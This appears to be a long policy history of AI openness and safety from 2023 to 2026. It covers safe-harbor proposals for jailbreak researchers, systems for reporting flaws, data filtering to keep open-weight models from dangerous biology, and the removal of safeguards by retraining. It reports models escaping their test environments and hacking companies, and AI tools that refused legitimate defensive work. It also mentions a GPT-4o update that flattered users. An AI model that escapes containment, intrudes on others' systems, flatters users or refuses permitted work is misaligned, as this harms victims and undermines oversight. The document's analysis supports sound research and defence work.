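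But Howard also claims that because a model does nothing until someone uses it, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". That doesn't follow, because explosives also do nothing until someone detonates them, yet governments regulate who may make and store them because punishing the bomber afterwards is not enough. Whether an AI model deserves similar treatment depends on how much damage it could help someone do, and how easily they could do it without the model.

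Enforcing rules on use also depends on someone noticing misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and close accounts. Partnership on AI notes that people can run many open models on fairly cheap hardware, possibly with nobody monitoring them, and can retrain them to remove safeguards. Other people can see a drone in flight, and Remote ID helps the police find its pilot, but a model on a home computer broadcasts no such signal, so investigators may learn of misuse only after the harm, if at all.

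Howard replies that controlling the spread of models is futile because people can copy them so easily. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on keeping a model secret for ever. Easy copying also means that a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot correct the mistake, which is a reason to test models carefully before release. In its 2023 paper, the coalition accepted risk assessment for open models as well as closed ones. The two positions are compatible because a government can regulate harmful uses and still require some checks before anyone publishes the weights.

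## Jailbreak researchers ask for protected testing, 2023–2026

People use most of the best-known chatbots through accounts that the company can close. The terms of use usually forbid jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some people write jailbreaks to find out where the safeguards fail, and since 2023 they have asked companies and the US government to let them do so without penalty. In return, they have offered to follow rules about how they test and what they publish. They don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can do at home.

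Researchers addressed this request for exemption mainly to companies, because companies had written most of the rules that restricted their testing. In 2000, rain forest puppy's disclosure policy had also mainly addressed companies.

### Who writes jailbreaks

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the activity had no settled name. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming (a military term for testing a defence by attacking it), and others preferred alchemy or spellcasting.

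Some of the 28 worked for Microsoft or Google. The group's job titles included research scientist and penetration tester, but also artist, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm". The jobs probably varied so much because people can attack a chatbot in ordinary language, without programming skill.

Many participants jailbroke models out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped to make the models safer. They posted their results on Twitter, Reddit and Discord and borrowed from one another. They were careful about credit, and one man stressed that most of the examples in his blog post were other people's work. Model developers also read these posts, because they urgently needed people who could find vulnerabilities in their products.

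Inie and colleagues report that none of the participants wanted to do harm or break the law. This result depends partly on the study's design, because they first approached the people who were most active in public discussions and they treat the absence of malice as part of what red teaming means. The interviews are good evidence about people who share jailbreaks openly, but they can't show what proportion of all jailbreakers such people make up, since fraudsters have little reason to volunteer for an interview.

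### Bans and lawsuits

Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 people, most of them academics, gave the fullest account of what researchers feared. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people's accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. The group withheld most of the details to protect the people involved.

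One case was public because it involved a member of the group, the artist Reid Southen. He had reported that Midjourney's generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company banned him repeatedly. Midjourney warned in its terms that if someone's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

A banned researcher can lose more than one project, because other work may depend on the same account. Researchers also worried about the two laws that had troubled security researchers, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because both allow private lawsuits. OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case.

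According to Longpre and colleagues, these fears changed what researchers studied. Some chose milder subjects, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Others showed their findings only to close contacts. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

The evidence for these effects is informal and comes from conversations among the group and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research. The conversations may understate the problem because they did not include anyone who had given up, but people campaigning for protection also had a reason to emphasise it.

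### The March 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. The first was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue people for good-faith research. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, waive any terms of service that prohibited it, and, if someone else sued the researchers, make it known that they had acted in good faith.

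The second promise, a technical safe harbor, concerned researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise them, would not restrict a study because it might embarrass the company, and would give anyone it suspended a transparent appeal. Both promises would cover every kind of output the company's usage policy forbade, including hate speech and false information as well as security flaws.

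In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users or disrupting services. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. Most of these duties come from coordinated disclosure, which security researchers had practised for two decades.

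A company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any reason, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments to separately protect testing that might produce them.

The hardest question was who should decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already protected some security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgement. Under the proposal, a researcher would have to be able to justify the work in court to keep the legal protection. For accounts, a university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse of their access. Alternatively, companies could go on deciding but let an independent reviewer hear appeals. The proposal sketches how that would work:

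1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving an institution, a timetable and the forbidden subjects it will cover.
2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they can suspend the account.
3. If they find one, they check the researcher's affiliation, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
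4. If they suspend the account anyway, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer and with a decision in about 30 days.

Registration would let a company tell known researchers from unknown attackers, which the US aviation regulator could not do with drone flyers while Section 336 was in force. But it would exclude many people who find jailbreaks. Several people Inie and colleagues interviewed, including the weed farm employee, would have had trouble naming a recognized research institution. Although the proposal criticises companies for favouring well-connected researchers, this version would favour people with university posts.

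In March 2024, none of seven leading developers offered full protection.

| Developer | Legal protection for outside testers | Appeal against suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, some research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only, at the company's discretion | None found |
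| Cohere | No safe harbor, but its policy allowed adversarial testing if the tester reported harmful outputs | None found |
| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI came closest. It had widened its policy after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the new wording left the policy's scope somewhat unclear. That change is the clearest sign that the proposal affected a company's behaviour.

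### The copyright petition

In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. A group of academics supported the petition, as did the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security and AI research. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also wrote to the office in favour of protecting AI research. Opponents included the bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared a broad exemption would help pirates.

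The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the research did not seem to violate Section 1201. A login counts as a digital lock, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has normally logged in already. Nothing in the evidence suggested that the system handles a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.

The office reached the same conclusion about two other common practices, opening a new account after a ban and getting around limits on how often a person can send requests. It added that it was not endorsing this conduct, and that breaking into a login system could still violate the law.

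The office also doubted that an exemption would help, because a company could still ban researchers. It quoted the safe harbor proposal itself, which acknowledges that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. Supporters had given no specific example of research that Section 1201 had stopped.

The evidence of harm from account bans was better, though limited. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his project. The office also thought an exemption could backfire by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

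The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, disagreed and supported an exemption. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as bypassing a digital lock. Because the two agencies read the law differently, researchers could not be sure how a court would read it.

The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal to exempt AI security research was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

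Some of those who had asked for protection were fairly pleased. Harley Geiger, who had spoken for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearings, wrote a commentary with Tanvi Chopra for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They said researchers threatened under Section 1201 could now cite the office's finding in their defence. They also warned that the finding was not an exemption, that some other methods might still break the law, and that the CFAA remained a risk. The next review is due in 2027.

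The finding gave researchers some legal clarity without requiring anything from them. It applies equally to someone who reports a jailbreak to the developer and someone who posts it online the same day. The exemption might have come with conditions, as the earlier one for security research did.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A company that adopts the safe harbor agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if someone else makes a claim against them. These commitments apply only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

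This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement does not mention appeals of account suspensions or an independent review of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

HackerOne offers the framework as a product to its own customers, and also sells them AI red teaming. It is a plausible broker because it needs testers to trust the terms and companies to accept them, but it has little reason to insist on a condition that its paying customers dislike. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter, and does not give the number of adopters.

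Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a chatbot discriminates, for example, may not count as security research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and created its framework when no further guidance came.

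OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept closer control of outside testing. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissioned their work, which took some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. Such programmes can give testers useful access, but they let the company choose who examines its product and what they examine.

### One report for several developers

Researchers who have permission to look for flaws still need to report them to someone who can act on them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and Anthropic's was the only one of the three run by a developer. Anonymity matters to people who fear a ban, although a developer might still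 be able to trace a report through its records of who used the model.

Eight of the systems coordinated with other organizations, but there was little sign that developers passed reports to competitors. The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so a researcher who wanted to warn all of them had to find and fill in several forms. Many people posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

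Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Those who reported flaws wanted a short form, while those who received reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it was. The resulting system, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the questions that apply to their case.

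The system starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the last is yes, the system directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

Otherwise, it turns the answers into a standard report that computers can read and suggests recipients based on the model involved. The researcher chooses among developers, security agencies and databases, and the system sends the report to all the chosen recipients at once. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which would attract attackers.

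OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organizations involved have agreed to connect to it. But receiving a report does not commit a company to fixing the flaw by any date, and the system gives the sender no legal protection. Each additional recipient is also another place from which an unfixed flaw could leak.

The published tests covered how easily researchers could use early versions of the system. Longpre and colleagues left for future research how the system affects the number of reports and the speed of response. Neither their paper nor HackerOne's announcement includes a count of flaws that developers repaired as a result. Google's Project Zero did publish repair figures for the software flaws it reported.

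### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much depends on who judges good faith. The security start-up Cathedral had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). This was a conventional break-in rather than a jailbreak, but Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which relies on similar promises.

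According to a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Cathedral reached meeting records, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and had not reached model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

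Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the programme's rules, and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

It is unclear from the public facts who was right. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January, allows only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. Opening a single salary record might meet that standard, but reading through internal chats might not, and it is unclear from the reports how much Cathedral read. The policy also requires testers to act "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable flaw, and Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, so a dramatic result would also be good advertising. Third-party software is a further problem because Anthropic can authorize tests only of its own systems,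 not its suppliers'.

Each side had an interest in its own version. Anthropic had written the rules, suffered the intrusion and then judged whether Cathedral had complied. The Post asked Alex Stamos, by then the security chief at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Stamos had led the June letter against restrictions on Anthropic's models, so he was hardly hostile to the company. But his opinion was about the value of the finding, which doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

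An independent reviewer of the kind proposed in 2024 could have compared Cathedral's account with Anthropic's records. If the company alone decides which testing is protected, the researchers who embarrass it most have the weakest protection, but any intruder can claim to have been helping if researchers make that decision themselves.

### Whether jailbreaks can be repaired

A good software patch stops even criminals from exploiting a flaw, but it is much less clear that a developer can repair a jailbreak this way. A developer may block one prompt, or train the model to refuse it, without stopping others that have the same effect. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that statistical safeguards, such as trained filters, may also miss a small percentage of unwanted content.

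In one test the office cited, a filter blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests and 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. The test used only 200 requests and dates from 2023, so it does not measure today's safeguards. A stricter filter would probably refuse more legitimate questions too, a problem that software patches seldom have.

A high success rate also protects less than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 98 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

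1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The chance of at least one success is 18 percent after ten attempts and 87 percent after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests may never work. Still, the calculation shows why companies suspend accounts. A ban after ten attempts would limit the chance of success to 18 percent, provided the attacker did not open another account.

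The technical safe harbor would remove that limit for anyone it covered. This is a good argument against covering people who say they are researchers only after a company has caught them, but a weaker one against covering researchers who register first, because the company knows who they are and can check their activity against their plan.

Unlike most software makers, developers of hosted models can change the model or its filters for all users at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

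Waiting 90 days before publication achieves less if developers can only partly repair jailbreaks, because a prompt that no longer works may still show an attacker how to write one that does. But if jailbreaks stay secret permanently, the public cannot judge a company's safety claims, and other developers may not learn that they have the same weakness. Outside testers have found serious failures, such as a version of GPT-4 giving instructions for making weapons and drugs. None of the work described here measures how much misuse published jailbreaks have caused or how much harm the reports have prevented.

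In studies that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, some researchers published only a few examples, shortened or removed harmful outputs, or left out all outputs. A researcher could go further by publishing how often the safeguards fail and on which subjects, while giving the working prompts only to developers. That would fit the evidence against publishing attack code for unpatched software. It would also reduce the open exchange from which the first jailbreakers, and the companies that watched them, learned how the models fail.

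## Open-weight safeguards under threat of a ban, 2025–2026

Anyone who can modify a model can, with enough effort, remove its safeguards. Developers of open-weight models cannot repair or recall the copies on other people's computers, so they need protections that take a long time to undo. In 2025 EleutherAI, which had helped write the open-source coalition's proposal to the EU two years earlier, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on one such protection. They tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

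### Filtering the training text

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous collection of text. Later training can teach the model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but usually leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the relevant documents before pretraining began. Their filter works in stages:

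1. Software searches every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". The researchers used another language model to compile the list from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the collection. This clears about 92 percent of the documents very cheaply.
3. A small AI classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to be dangerous.
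4. The filter removes every document that scores above a set threshold.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining text, including a good deal of harmless biology.

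To test the filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered and unfiltered models all processed 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The researchers then gave them WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but closely related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent. The researchers also prepared versions of the test in which the wording of the options gave less help in guessing the answer.

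O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

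Collecting 300 million tokens would be a nuisance for an attacker, since that is roughly the length of 3,000 books on a specialised subject. But it is only about 0.05 percent of the text originally used to train the model. A well-funded group could collect more, and the experiment can't show how long the protection would last. The filter seems most useful against people with little money or expertise, who may also gain the most from a model's help.

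The filter also has a more immediate weakness, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The researchers found that a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with a search tool.

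The models were also small, and the researchers did not train them to compete with the best models of their size. A larger model might use the harmless text that remained to work out some of what the filter had removed. A low score on WMDP-Bio is only indirect evidence that a model would be little help to someone making a weapon.

### Where filtering may not work

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern how far results like this one extend. Filtering out an entire field of science seems to protect a model fairly durably. Filtering has worked less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests, and on very narrow scientific topics. One team found that a filter applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, had no useful effect. Comparisons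 are difficult because developers seldom publish how much text they removed.

It is also unclear whether filtering can keep a model from learning to hack. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a model that knew nothing about breaking into computers would be little use for protecting them. Much of the argument over open models in 2026 was about hacking, but the best evidence for filtering comes from biology.

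Other problems on the list arise after training. To learn how dangerous an open model could be, a developer has to test it after hostile retraining as well as in its original form. The review also suggests staged releases, in which the developer offers limited access and watches for trouble before publishing the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

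Like a software patch, a data filter works without the cooperation of dangerous users, but the developer must apply it before training, and an attacker can choose among developers. If nine out of ten developers of equally capable open models filter their data, anyone who wants help with a pathogen can still download the tenth model. Until someone publishes an unfiltered model of that quality, the filters delay attackers, which may allow enough time to prepare vaccines or other defences.

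### Why people run their own models

Developers do the filtering, while the people who download models have other priorities. Many of them discuss their projects on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running open models on one's own equipment. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written on the forum between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

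Members valued privacy, the freedom to experiment, and protection from sudden changes to a service they relied on. Running a model on their own computers gave them that protection because nobody could withdraw it, but regulators worried for the same reason. A safeguard that let developers switch off old copies would take away much of what members valued.

Members also wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship by AI companies. Some of that demand is understandable, because a model that refuses too readily is less useful to a novelist or a security analyst. But developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests can expect many of their users to prefer one that complies. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Filtering may meet less resistance, because a model that knows little virology can still answer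 questions on other subjects.

The forum's members disagreed about what counts as open. Some of those whom Lee and colleagues call purists think a developer should publish the training data and code as well as the weights, while pragmatists welcome any release they can use. Publishing the data would also help with safety, because outsiders can't check a claim about filtered data without seeing the data. EleutherAI and its partners published their data, code and models.

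Members build shared tools, including datasets, evaluation methods and the software that runs models. That software would be a good place for safety measures. If a popular program filtered harmful requests by default, a determined person could turn the filter off, but many others would leave it on. The study covered how members understood openness, why they adopted open models and how they solved problems together, so it gives little indication of whether they would accept such a default.

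No forum could make a promise to government on behalf of all these people. In nearly two years, 61,408 accounts commented on r/LocalLLaMA, and in the researchers' sample the typical account had commented only once. Even if all of them followed a code of conduct, their number would be small compared with the downloads of a single popular model, though one person may download a model many times. Moderators can delete a post or ban an account, but they can't take the model away from the user.

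### Moderation tools and model-sharing sites

Websites have more control than forums over what people share. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in February 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, develops free, open-source software that helps sites find and review harmful material. Small sites can use it instead of building their own. The software works only where somebody runs a site and wants to moderate it, so it doesn't check images as people generate them at home.

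Sites that host models can act earlier, by refusing to distribute models made for abuse. This matters because modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to the Internet Watch Foundation and a 2025 study by Hawkins and others, both cited in Casper and colleagues' review. A general-purpose image model has many legitimate uses, but a version trained to imitate a particular woman's face has far fewer.

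Civitai, a popular site for sharing modified image models, banned models and images depicting real people in May 2025. Its card payment processor was dropping the site over its sexual content, and Civitai told its users, who had not proposed the ban, that it had to make the change to continue talks with other payment companies. New laws probably mattered too, since the US had just made it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent.

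Payment companies had power over Civitai that users lacked, because the site needed their services to stay in business. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, they supplied a severe penalty near the top of the enforcement pyramid, although no public body had decided that the site deserved it. Their power did not extend beyond the site, so people who had already downloaded a banned model could keep it or share it somewhere that did not take card payments.

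### Kimi K3 and the threats of July 2026

The US government had restricted AI models before it turned to Chinese ones. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Alex Stamos and other security professionals protested the order that month.

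Then the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in ability to the best American ones. Officials considered the blacklist, advisory and liability order that Axios described on July 20. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could impose sanctions if foreign developers were stealing from American companies. He was referring to distillation, in which a developer uses one model's outputs to help train another.

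Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, doubted that Kimi K3 owed its quality to distilling Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly and was switched off for part of that time. Whoever is right, users of open models could answer fears of misuse with filters or incident reports, but no safety measure would satisfy an official who objected that a model was built through theft or came from a particular country. The drone duties of August 2026 left hobby flyers in the same position.

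A third kind of threat followed an accident in which closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments during security tests and hacked other companies. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on July 23 that a new bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This could work for a model on a company's own servers, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, as developers pointed out when California considered a shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

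### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was among the companies that OpenAI's models hacked, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Supporters of open models soon cited the company's response as their best example. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* reports that Hugging Face's defenders first tried closed AI tools, which blocked their forensic work because the tools could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

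The case supports the claim that defenders sometimes need a model they control. The defenders were responding urgently to real malicious activity, and a refusal delayed them. A ban on Chinese models already in effect before the intrusion might have removed the tool that worked. The case also weakens the view that closed models are safe by default, since the attack came from closed models.

But this is one case, reported by a company that sells the chips used to run open models. The same qualities would have helped an intruder, because GLM 5.2 did not refuse to work on an attack and nobody outside could monitor it. Closed-model companies could instead verify security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, much as Longpre and colleagues had proposed for registered researchers. But verification might be too slow for a small company in the middle of an attack, and it would leave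 the decision with the AI company.

### What the letter and the alliance contained

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on July 24, and the Open Secure AI Alliance launched three days later. In August, members of the alliance published their draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting security incidents confidentially. All three addressed safety but offered different things.

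| | Letter of July 24 | Alliance launch, July 27 | Draft exchange, August 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted risks | Developers lose control of published weights; modified versions are hard to trace or reverse | People can weaken safeguards or use open models for cyberattacks | AI systems fail, and companies keep the lessons to themselves |
| Working tools | None | Software for testing agents, verifying their identity, finding bugs and storing weights safely | None yet; reusable tests and detection rules planned |
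| Binding commitments | None | None | Reporting deadlines for members, if the draft takes effect |
| Requests to government | Fund computing and shared data; avoid premature restrictions; treat distillation as legitimate unless it is unlawful | Treat open models as defensive assets; avoid blanket restrictions; invest in shared tools | Agencies may attend as observers without control |

In the letter, Nvidia and the other signatories were frank about the risks and asked the government to pay for much of the remedy, including datasets and evaluation tools. They also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but waiting until the harm has occurred would be a poor policy for something like a pandemic. None of them promised to filter training data, test a model under hostile retraining, or delay the release of one that failed.

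Willison, who writes a well-known blog on AI, was surprised only by the letter's defence of distillation, which had little to do with safety. Some signatories develop models and could benefit from a permissive rule on distillation. Such a rule could hurt companies whose outputs others copy.

The alliance's tools were more substantial. Nvidia released NOOA, research software that makes AI agents' behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a file format that prevents a downloaded model from secretly running malicious code, and Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and try to prove they exist. Several of these projects existed before anyone threatened a ban in July, so the alliance can take only part of the credit.

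The tools also address a different risk from the one the letter admits. They help careful organizations protect themselves from bad files, faulty agents and intruders. They don't stop a stranger from retraining a published model to assist an attack, or help anyone trace the model afterwards. Better defences may still reduce the damage, but how much depends on how many organizations install them, including hospitals and small businesses that tend to be slow with updates.

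### Who signed

Few of the letter's 25 original signatories were users in the ordinary sense. Only Mariana Minerals, a mining company, clearly earns its revenue outside computing and investment. Another seven (Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx) sell software or services that they can build on other developers' models, and counting them as users brings the total to eight. None of the signatories is accountable to the people who run models at home.

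More companies joined quickly. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI. OpenAI and Google had not signed at first, and Masnick attributes their change of mind to the attention their absence received. With their signatures, the letter looked more like a shared industry position, though it was no more representative of users.

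The alliance had a somewhat better claim. Its partners came to include Capital One, DoorDash, Uber and Visa, which mainly use AI to run other businesses, and EleutherAI and Nous Research, which both have roots in the open-model community. But they were a small minority among chipmakers, cloud providers and security firms. Large companies that use AI also have different interests from hobbyists, since a bank can comply with a testing or reporting rule that a volunteer could not.

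### Reporting incidents to the exchange

The draft exchange contains the nearest thing to a binding commitment in the whole campaign. Under the proposal, a member would have to report when its AI system got into someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorized. Certain near misses would count too. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the main deadlines:

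| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send the exchange a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the instructions given to the agent, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared this evidence to an aircraft's flight recorder. The draft would not excuse an operator whose agent had treated a real system as a simulation. That is a sensible rule after the escapes from test environments, because the victim suffers the same damage either way.

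These duties are much more precise than the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes. An outsider could check whether a company had published its report within 30 days. But membership is voluntary, so a company that found a report too embarrassing could leave, or decide that publishing it was not "appropriate".

The exchange also lacks an important protection offered by the aviation reporting system it copies. Pilots have a strong reason to report their mistakes to NASA, because the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. Axios found no such formal protection for companies that report to the exchange. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been very little resistance and that people wanted to share. They may be less willing to when a report could help a customer sue them. An industry group cannot grant immunity, so the alliance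 could reasonably have asked the government for a narrow safe harbor.

The draft also does not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed the models that had escaped their tests, because neither company belonged to the alliance. Alliance members that were victims, such as Hugging Face, could report incidents from their side but would not have the flight recorder. The draft has even less reach over people who misuse modified models at home, since they would not join and might be impossible to identify.

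Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2, 2026, about five weeks after the launch. This gave competitors some assurance that a chipmaker would not control the shared project, although Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the foundation already played a similar role. The transfer changed which companies could dominate the alliance, but it still answered largely to companies because the foundation depends on corporate members. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes the alliance's aim as defining safe AI use from within the industry.

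By early September the Open Secure AI Alliance had released or gathered software, recruited more than 100 organizations and drafted the exchange's rules. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented the exchange as a proposal open for comment. People could use the tools, but the reporting duties were not yet in force, and no one had published figures on incidents prevented or attacks stopped.

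### Anthropic's call for testing

Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign the letter, rejected a ban on open-weight models in its reply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

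He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would check models before release for cyber risks, biological risks and signs that they might act against their developers' intentions. Amodei praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

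He was most worried about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine or treatment takes years to develop and distribute. The letter relies on the experience of open-source software, but defenders can patch a program faster than they can respond to a new virus. If he is right, that experience is a poor guide to biological risk. Testing could show how much a model helps, but it could not fully settle whether wide access favours attackers or defenders, because that also depends on laboratories, hospitals and what other models are available.

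The same test would affect open and closed models differently. A company that hosts its own model can pass using monitoring and filters on its servers. Testers should assume that anyone can remove such protections from an open model, so they would need to examine it without them and after hostile retraining. An open model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passed. That result is fair if the open model is more dangerous, but supporters of open models are right that a uniform rule would not be neutral in practice.

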